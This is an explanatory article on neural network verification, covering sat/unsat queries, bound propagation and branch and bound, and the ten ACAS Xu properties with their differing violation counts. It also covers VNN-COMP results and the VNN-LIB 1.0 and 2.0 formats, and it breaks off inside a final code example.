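# Standard properties for verifying neural networks, and how their violations are counted

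## Networks, properties and a verifier's answers

Neural network verification tries to prove what a trained network will output for every input in a stated region. Ordinary testing checks the network's outputs on a large sample of inputs, but a network with real-valued inputs has effectively infinitely many possible inputs, so it may do well on the sample and still go wrong on an input that nobody tried. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and a precise statement about its behaviour, and looks for either a proof of the statement or an input that refutes it. Since 2020, a yearly competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared sets of tasks.

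The statements are narrower than one might hope. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it would be hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network for the task. But one can state mathematically that small changes to a given picture must not change the predicted class, a property called local robustness. One can also state that a network advising aircraft must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements of this second kind about prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

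### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant to each result (the bias, b) and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, called the activation. If z is the previous layer's output, the next layer computes σ(Wz + b), and the network is the composition of its layers. Training sets the values in W and b, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a mathematical function.

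The most important activation in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. The unit is called active in the first case and inactive in the second, and it is linear in each state. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear too, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

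Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network has two inputs and a single ReLU, with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, so the input region is the unit square. The output is 0 on the lower left half of the square, where x1 + x2 is at most 1. Beyond the diagonal, it rises linearly to 1 at the corner (1, 1). The networks in competitions have more kinds of layer and are much larger (one image classifier in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters), but they too are fixed functions from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

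### The property and its negation

A property has two parts. The precondition P says which inputs it covers, and the set of those inputs is the input region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The postcondition Q says what the output must satisfy for every input in the region. Written out, the property is

for all x: if P(x), then Q(N(x)).

For the small network, let P be the unit square and let Q require an output of at most 0.5. The property is false because the input (0.9, 0.8) lies in the square and its output is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. An input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is a counterexample.

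Verifiers receive the question the other way round. As Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, explain, the field took its notation from the people who build satisfiability solvers, programs that take a set of constraints and look for values that meet all of them at once. Such a program deals in "there is", while a property is a "for all". The bridge is that a "for all" statement fails exactly when a counterexample exists, so the query describes the counterexample:

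there is an x such that P(x) and not Q(N(x)).

That is why the query negates the postcondition. Sat means that the constraints have a solution, so some input breaks the property, while unsat means that they have none and the property holds. For the small network, the constraints are that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and that the output is above 0.5. The correct answer is sat, with (0.9, 0.8) as one possible witness.

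Some papers and specification files state the negation of the property, which can confuse readers. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses "postcondition" for the negated condition, so its Q describes the unwanted outputs. A VNN-COMP specification file also defines a counterexample, so the file for the small network would contain "output above 0.5". Negation also changes the logical structure. Local robustness requires the right class to score higher than every other class. Its negation is that at least one other class scores as high or higher, which is an "or" over all the wrong classes.

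*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls each task given to a verifier an instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with a hundred images, each of which gives a separate robustness property. A verifier that can neither prove nor refute a property returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

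### Looking for a counterexample

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its standard reference, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is about training image classifiers and uses PGD to look for the altered input with the highest loss. A verifier replaces the loss with a measure of how close the output is to breaking the postcondition. PGD starts from a point in the input region, computes the direction in which the measure grows fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest place inside it, and then it repeats the process. On the small network, the output at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.2 and grows equally in both inputs. Steps of 0.1 in each input lead to (0.7, 0.7) with output 0.4 and then to (0.8, 0.8) with output 0.6, which is a counterexample. From (0.2, 0.3), PGD cannot move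 because the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero, as it is in half of the square. Restarting from random points helps, but no number of failed attempts shows that the property holds.

### Proving that there is none

A proof has to cover all inputs at once. Bound propagation does this by passing intervals through the layers instead of single numbers. For example, if both inputs lie in a smaller box between 0 and 0.7, then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 0.4, so the output after the ReLU lies between 0 and 0.4. Since the output cannot exceed 0.5, the property holds everywhere in this smaller box, though it fails on the full square.

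Interval arithmetic takes little computation, but it loses track of how quantities depend on one another. Bollig gives a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). On the unit square its output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by 1, the second by 1 and the third by 0, which gives an upper bound of 2, because it does not account for the fact that x1 − x2 can reach 1 only when x2 is 0. This bound is too loose to prove, for example, the true property that the output is at most 1.5.

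Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. If we split the square at x2 = 0.5, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5 in the lower half, and the reverse is true in the upper half. The limit is then 1.5 in each half, so the proof that failed on the whole square succeeds on both halves. In general, the splitting continues until every piece has a proof or some piece yields a real counterexample. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes splitting on a single ReLU inside the network instead of on the input box, with one branch for its active case and one for its inactive case. The difficulty was then to make the bounds take account of each branch's case without calling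 a slow linear-programming solver every time. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built this information into bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors, and reported speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programming. The verifier built on their method, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2026.

The 2026 results show how much splitting adds. Ladner and colleagues list a deliberately simple entry named SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then bound propagation, with no splitting. It returned 1,007 sat answers, about 85 per cent as many as the 1,182 from the winner, α,β-CROWN. It returned 544 unsat answers, a little over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and the organisers counted it in 17 benchmarks, against 24 for α,β-CROWN. Still, one would expect the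 larger gap on unsat, because proving a property takes more computation than finding a counterexample.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never answers unsat when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance in its scope. Bound propagation alone is sound because its bounds include every output the network can produce, but it is incomplete because those bounds may be too wide to decide an instance. Adding branch and bound can make it complete while keeping it sound.

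Definitions of completeness vary a little. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) also requires that every reported violation be real, which rules out methods that report a violation whenever their overestimate of the output range overlaps the forbidden outputs. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is an example of an unsound tool. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and numerical optimisation, so the true range may extend beyond the estimate. Its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

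Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it can have bugs. The 2026 organisers counted one answer by α,β-CROWN that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 by NeuralSAT (which came fourth) and 955 by a newcomer, Agate, whose developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute error in the code that wrote them out. Proofs also usually concern a network that computes with exact or full-precision numbers, while the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses that difference to build networks that mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. An unsat answer is therefore a theorem about the mathematical function, and it may not hold for the running software.

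### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on input and output is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm settles every such query in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Verification is hard because each ReLU can be either active or inactive. The small network has one ReLU, so there are two cases. If the ReLU is active, any point of the square with x1 + x2 − 1 above 0.5 solves the query, and such points exist. If it is inactive, the output is 0 and the query has no solution. Each case is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs give up to 2^n cases, and each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs.

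There is probably no shortcut through that many cases, because 3-SAT, a known hard problem, can be turned into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or that" over true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. A ReLU can act as the "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and an input is a satisfying assignment if the sum equals the number of clauses. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such an input exists could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

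Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and fixed two gaps in the published proof. First, the device meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. Second, Katz and colleagues had proposed the counterexample itself as the way to check a "yes" answer, without showing that a suitable one can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units, which reduces the rest of the check to a linear program. The result therefore stands. They show that it holds even for networks with just one layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks only four neurons wide whose input is a single number between 0 and 1.

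Verification can still be practical, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. The small network shows one reason. If both inputs are at most 0.4, x1 + x2 − 1 is always negative, so the ReLU is always inactive and there is no case to split.

### Two numbers of violations

A sat answer means that at least one counterexample exists, and verifiers don't look for more. "The number of violations" can mean two things. Over a benchmark, it is the number of violated instances, those with at least one counterexample. Within a single instance, it is the number of violating inputs, which Marzari and colleagues divide by the number of all inputs in the region to get a violation rate. The small network on the unit square is one violated instance, and its violating inputs fill the corner where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. An instance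 counts once whether one input violates the property or nearly all do, so the two numbers can differ.

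## The ten ACAS Xu properties

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, credit ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, with prompting much of the research on neural network verification. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for it in 2017 are still a benchmark at VNN-COMP. Published violation counts for the same 45 networks include 34, 35, 36 and 47 because people count violations in different ways.

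### The system and its networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer system meant to reduce the risk of collision further, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of the aircraft it protects (the ownship) and another nearby (the intruder), and advises the ownship either to carry on or to turn. The developers solved an optimisation problem to find the best advisory for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table is more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. The neural networks that approximate it need less than 3 megabytes.

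A single network could replace the table, but a large network takes longer to run. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how to avoid this by splitting the table into smaller ones and training a small network on each. These networks ran as fast as a table lookup and performed as well as the table in simulations.

Seven quantities describe an encounter:

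| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
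| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

The designers allowed nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and five previous advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. A network's name gives the positions of its previous advisory and its τ in these lists, so N2,3 is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 5 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs.

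Each network outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict", or COC, means that the aircraft can keep its course. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards.

### The properties

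Earlier collision-avoidance software went through 1.5 million simulated encounters on its way to certification. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks. They wanted to prove that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that advisories are consistent within a region of similar encounters, and that strong turns do not appear when vertical separation will last a long time. Their appendix defines the properties as follows:

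| No. | Situation | Input limits | Networks | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | ρ ≥ 55947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 | COC score at most 1500 |
| 2 | intruder distant and much slower | same as property 1 | the 36 whose previous advisory is not COC | COC score is not the highest |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | 42: all except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | COC score is not the lowest |
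| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | same 42 as property 3 | COC score is not the lowest |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | N1,1 | strong right has the lowest score |
| 6 | intruder far away | 12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592 or −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | N1,1 | COC has the lowest score |
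| 7 | large vertical separation | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; θ and ψ from −3.141592 to 3.141592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | N1,9 | neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | N2,9 | weak left or COC has the lowest score |
| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | 2000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | N3,3 | strong left has the lowest score |
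| 10 | intruder far away | 36000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | N4,5 | COC has the lowest score |

Angles run counter-clockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. A ψ of 0 means both aircraft have the same heading, and a ψ close to 3.14 or −3.14 means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. Most of the input regions are single boxes, but property 6 has two because it leaves out intruders that are roughly ahead. The box for property 4 is flat because ψ is fixed at one value.

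The distance limit in properties 1 and 2 is 55947.691 feet in the original, but it also appears elsewhere as 55947.961, with two digits swapped. The difference of about a quarter of a foot hardly changes the properties, but an exact comparison of results requires the correct number.

### Property 2 worked through

The precondition of property 2 is that the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 350 metres per second), and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less (about 18 metres per second). Both angles can take any value in their range. If the upper limits are those of property 7, this region takes up about one five-thousandth of the input range by volume.

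The postcondition is that COC must not have the highest of the five scores. Since the lowest score wins, the highest score belongs to the advisory that the network recommends least. A counterexample is therefore an encounter in this corner for which COC ranks last. As a query for a verifier, the property becomes the limits on the inputs together with four conditions that must all be true:

score(COC) ≥ score(weak left)
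score(COC) ≥ score(weak right)
score(COC) ≥ score(strong left)
score(COC) ≥ score(strong right)

To search for a counterexample, one can subtract each of the other four scores from the COC score and use PGD to increase the smallest difference. The search succeeds when that difference reaches zero. A proof has to show that at every point in the region some other advisory scores higher than COC. That advisory can vary from point to point, so a verifier can split the region and use strong right in one piece and weak right in another.

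Suppose a network returns 30 for COC, 5 for weak left, 22 for weak right, 12 for strong left and 26 for strong right. The input violates property 2 because COC has the highest score, and the advisory is weak left, which has the lowest score. If the COC score were 25, strong right would have the highest score and the input would no longer violate the property, but the advisory would still be weak left. Property 2 tests only whether COC has the highest score, so a network could satisfy it and still give needless turn advisories throughout the region.

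Properties 3 and 4 reverse the inequalities. Their counterexamples are inputs for which COC has the lowest score, so a violation directly changes the network's advisory, telling the aircraft to carry on.

### What a violation means for safety

In the region covered by property 2, the aircraft would take at least 44 seconds to meet, even if they flew straight at each other at 1,200 and 60 feet per second. A violation therefore means that the network advises a turn when there is no urgent need for one. This is undesirable because ACAS X is also meant to keep unnecessary alerts to a minimum, but it is not a near miss, since the other aircraft is far away.

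Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 of the 36 networks they tested and reported that this was acceptable behaviour. They attributed the violations to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That advisory was a turn for all 36 networks, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This bias explains why COC is not the preferred advisory better than it explains why COC comes last, behind even turns in the opposite direction.

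Property 1 slightly limits how severe a violation of property 2 can be. It covers the same input region and requires the COC score to be at most 1500. If property 1 holds, any input that violates property 2 has all five scores at or below 1500, because no other score exceeds the COC score at that input.

A violation of property 3 would be far more serious. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. In property 4, the ownship is catching up with a slower aircraft and would reach it in roughly three to nine seconds. In either case, "clear of conflict" would be the wrong advice if the aircraft were at the same height.

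The original tests probably left out N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 because these networks are for encounters in which the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. By then they will have passed each other, one above the other. The previous advisory was COC, so it seems reasonable for the network to repeat it. So even for properties 3 and 4, the meaning of a violation depends on the network.

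Property 8 requires N2,9 to output either COC or a continued weak left turn, and Katz and colleagues found an input for which it did neither. At that input, the network's output also differed from that of the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

Outside researchers cannot repeat that correction exactly, because the original training data are unavailable. The networks learned to approximate the table, so without its entries it is also hard to tell whether a counterexample comes from the network's approximation or from the table itself. Work on repaired and retrained ACAS Xu networks therefore has to use substitute data.

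Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory at a single moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran call analysis of single advisories open-loop and analysis of the full sequence closed-loop. They point out that most work on these networks has been open-loop, although the system is meant to avoid collisions. They analysed an approximation of the closed loop by working backwards from unsafe states. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant and ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies only straight ahead, but they still found the early prototype unsafe. Proving the ten properties therefore does not show that the system is safe, and a violation of property 2 does not by itself show that a collision is possible.

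### From ten properties to 186 instances

The original assignment of properties to networks gives 171 pairs: 45 for property 1, 36 for property 2, 42 each for properties 3 and 4, and one for each of the other six. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the competition instead applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, following later work by the original team, and properties 5 to 10 to one network each. The total is therefore 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The 15 extra instances come from applying property 2 to nine more networks and properties 3 and 4 to three more each.

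In 2023 the verifier nnenum decided all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The running times on each instance and the totals for each tool show which properties the 47 counterexamples belong to. Another verifier, Marabou, took less than a hundredth of a second on 43 instances and at least three seconds on every other instance it solved, as one would expect if it found counterexamples to the 43 immediately and had to search on the rest. Of these 43 instances, 36 belong to property 2, three each to properties 3 and 4, and one to property 8. The totals for the different tools are consistent only if the remaining four counterexamples are one for property 7 and three more for property 2.

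| Property | Verdicts of Katz and colleagues | Their mean time per solved network | Verdicts in 2023, reconstructed from running times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours | 45 hold |
| 2 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 38 minutes | 6 hold, 39 violated |
| 3 | 42 hold | 11 minutes | 42 hold, 3 violated |
| 4 | 42 hold | 5 minutes | 42 hold, 3 violated |
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | holds |
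| 6 | holds | 50 hours | holds |
| 7 | timed out | – | violated |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | violated |
| 9 | holds | 28 hours | holds |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | holds |
| Total | 130 hold, 36 violated, 5 timed out | – | 139 hold, 47 violated |

Six of the 47 violations are of properties 3 and 4, and all six are on N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9, the networks left out of the original tests. Both properties hold on the 42 networks for which they were intended. The three excluded networks cover cases in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so these violations do not show that the networks send aircraft into head-on collisions.

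The same table accounts for the other published figures, including the count of 34 networks that violate property 2. That count covers the 36 networks of the original assignment, and the property holds on two of them, N3,3 and N4,2. The other five of the 39 violations are on N1,2 to N1,6. The previous advisory for these five networks was COC, so a bias towards repeating the previous advisory cannot explain why COC comes last.

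Katz and colleagues reported 35 and the later count is 34, so the results conflict on one network. Katz and colleagues warned that their program used floating-point arithmetic and that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The conflict could therefore come from a rounding error, but it could also come from a mistake in the published table.

Another figure is that 36 of the 45 networks are unsafe. Under the original assignment, the later verdicts give 36 violations (34 of property 2, one of property 7 and one of property 8), but in only 35 different networks, because N2,9 violates both property 2 and property 8. The older count of 35 networks for property 2, plus N1,9 for property 7, also gives 36, and these are all different networks. Under the competition's assignment, 42 networks violate at least one property, and only N1,1, N3,3 and N4,2 pass every property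 applied to them.

All of these figures count instances or networks, so none of them is a violation rate.

### From days to seconds

When Katz and colleagues began, general-purpose solvers could do little with networks of this size. The team tried eight simpler queries on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex, the team's own program, solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

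Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. The search then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Reluplex also tightens the limits on the variables during the search, and the team often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle whether each of the others was active or inactive.

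Even so, the solved cases across the ten properties took about ten days of computation in total, and five more cases timed out. Property 1 alone needed over 1.5 million splits.

By 2023 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance. The organisers chose it because 186 instances of that length just fit within the six hours allowed per benchmark. Property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours, took nnenum 3.7 seconds. Property 9 went from 28 hours to about two seconds, and property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, took nnenum about 31 seconds. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors and Reluplex was a proof of concept. But hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speedup of almost 50,000 times on property 6.

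The networks also suit the methods that verifiers now use. Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input box into many small pieces, which is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. PyRAT, which came third in 2023, split the inputs this way on smaller networks.

### What a nearly solved benchmark can measure

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes much between the leading verifiers. Brix and colleagues give 1,860 points to nnenum for its 186 correct answers, 1,840 to NeuralSAT, 1,820 to PyRAT and 1,810 to Marabou. Only five instances separate first place from fourth. The competition had also dropped its bonus for speed, so a tool that answered in one second scored the same as one that needed a hundred. nnenum, the only tool with a perfect result on ACAS Xu, came fifth overall, partly because it entered only six of the ten scored benchmarks.

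The benchmark can still expose errors. α,β-CROWN solved 185 instances correctly but came only fifth on ACAS Xu, with 1,700 points, because it lost 150 points for a single incorrect answer or missing counterexample on property 7. It had as many proofs as nnenum, so the instance it got wrong must have a counterexample. A set of 186 instances with settled answers is useful for finding bugs, particularly in a new tool before its developers move on to networks where nobody knows the answer.

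The benchmark also separates mature tools from weaker or more experimental ones. In 2023, NNV decided only 95 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 27. The few hard cases are still informative, because they show differences between networks that an average over all 45 would hide. On property 2, PyRAT did not solve N3,3, N4,2 or N5,3 within the time limit, although it found most of the counterexamples on other networks in under a second.

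In 2026 the benchmark was still in use, alongside new monotonic and isomorphic variants. Ladner and colleagues tightened the check on counterexamples that year. Earlier rounds had accepted inputs that were outside the region by up to a small tolerance, so a property that holds could appear to have a counterexample. The input must now satisfy the original limits exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the answer to penalise tools that claim a proof.

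Researchers also test new methods on the ACAS Xu networks. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that builds sets containing only outputs the network can produce, whereas bound propagation overestimates the output range. The method builds each set by following a randomly chosen case at each ReLU. If a set contains a forbidden output, the network definitely violates the property. If many attempts find no violation, the program reports that the property holds with a certain level of confidence, which is weaker than a proof.

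Liang and colleagues label violated properties UNSAT and properties that hold SAT, the reverse of the VNN-COMP convention. Copying their SAT column into a table of VNN-COMP results would therefore list properties that hold as violated.

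## The other standard properties and the format they are written in

A verifier at VNN-COMP receives each task as two main files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. The other contains the query in VNN-LIB, a format that Brix and colleagues date to the competition's second round in 2021. Because the files are separate, a verifier can work on the same network file that a product runs, without translating it first.

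VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, an input language for satisfiability solvers. Each line that starts with "assert" adds a condition, and the operator comes before the things it compares, so (<= X0 1.0) means that X0 is at most 1. In version 1.0, X0, X1 and so on are the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on are the outputs. Take the small network from the beginning, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), on the unit square with a required output of at most 0.5. Its query is:

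```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 0.5))
```

The last line is the negated postcondition. The known counterexample (0.9, 0.8) meets all five conditions, so the answer is sat.

Local robustness needs an "or". Suppose a classifier has two inputs and three classes with scores Y0, Y1 and Y2, and correctly puts the point (0.5, 0.3) in class 0. To check that the class stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.1, one writes:

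```
(assert (>= X0 0.4))
(assert (<= X0 0.6))
(assert (>= X1 0.2))
(assert (<= X1 0.4))
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

If the scores at some point in this box are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.4, class 1 scores higher than class 0 and the property fails. A proof has to show that neither class 1 nor class 2 scores higher than class 0 anywhere in the box.

Competition files all have this general form, a disjunction of conjunctions, which is a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must hold together. In the robustness query each alternative has one condition, while property 2 of ACAS Xu has a single alternative with four conditions. The inputs can also have alternatives, such as the two boxes of ACAS Xu property 6. A robustness query for 100 classes has 99 alternatives but still counts as one instance.

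### What version 1.0 could not express

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four shortcomings of version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so verifiers came to accept different dialects. It had no mathematical definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier interprets queries correctly. It provided no way to specify whether the numbers are floating-point or real. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output.

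Sources disagree about what arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both may be right in practice, because version 1.0 had no official grammar, so the expressions a file could contain depended on the verifier.

Benchmark authors got around these limits by moving part of the property into the network. LinearizeNN is an example. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its authors had approximated the network with a set of linear models, each with a margin of error. They wanted to check that the network's output stays within the margin. The allowed range then depends on the input:

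A·x + b + lower margin ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

According to the paper, VNN-LIB could not express a limit of this kind. The paper therefore adds a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the other layers to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output.

The same trick works on the small network. Its output on the unit square never differs by more than 0.25 from the linear function 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25. To verify this, we can extend the network so that it outputs the difference

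D = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.25.

The query then needs only fixed limits, with D either above 0.25 or below −0.25. The answer is unsat, because D falls from 0.25 to −0.25 as x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 1, and rises back to 0.25 as x1 + x2 goes from 1 to 2.

In ml4acopf, much more of the property is built into the network. The benchmark is about AC optimal power flow, the problem of running generators so that they meet demand within the physical limits of the grid. An ordinary ReLU network predicts a solution. The constraints on alternating current involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that calculate how badly the prediction violates each constraint. The functions that are difficult for a verifier therefore come from the property rather than the predictor.

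Roy and colleagues object that merging models means the file tested is no longer the file in use. This matters little when an added layer only measures a violation. The change is larger in NN4Sys, a benchmark from computer systems. One of its applications originally used a tree of small networks, in which the output of one network selects the next. Verifiers could not handle this switch, so NN4Sys replaced the tree with one larger network trained to do the whole job, and a proof about that network does not apply to the tree.

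### Types and arithmetic in version 2.0

A file in VNN-LIB 2.0 states its version, declares one or more networks and then lists the conditions. The declaration for the small network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
```

The numbers in square brackets give the sizes of the input and output, and the conditions refer to X[0], X[1] and Y[0]. The type float32 means that the network computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Writing "real" instead allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Many verifiers already do this implicitly, and the new type makes clear whether an unsat result applies to the floating-point network or to the function on real numbers.

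Version 2.0 also supports networks with several inputs and outputs, such as an image together with data about it, and allows conditions on values inside the network. Its meaning no longer depends on a particular release of ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues instead specify what a network format has to supply, such as its number types and the function that each model computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of those requirements. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

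Ladner and colleagues present nonlinear operations as another advance. The grammar contains addition, subtraction and multiplication, so an author can multiply two inputs together or square an output. It has no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf would still need its extra layers. LinearizeNN would not need its skip connection, because a condition can compare an output directly with an expression in the inputs. For the small network, the upper limit from the example above becomes:

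```
(assert (> Y[0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) (* 0.5 X[1]))))
```

Adoption of version 2.0 was quick. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

### Why monotonicity needs two copies of a network

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. No single input can violate this. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, where the second is higher than the first but gives a lower output. The query therefore needs two sets of input variables, each with its own copy of the network. For the small network and its first input, the query in version 2.0 is as follows, leaving out the lines that keep all inputs between 0 and 1:

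```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
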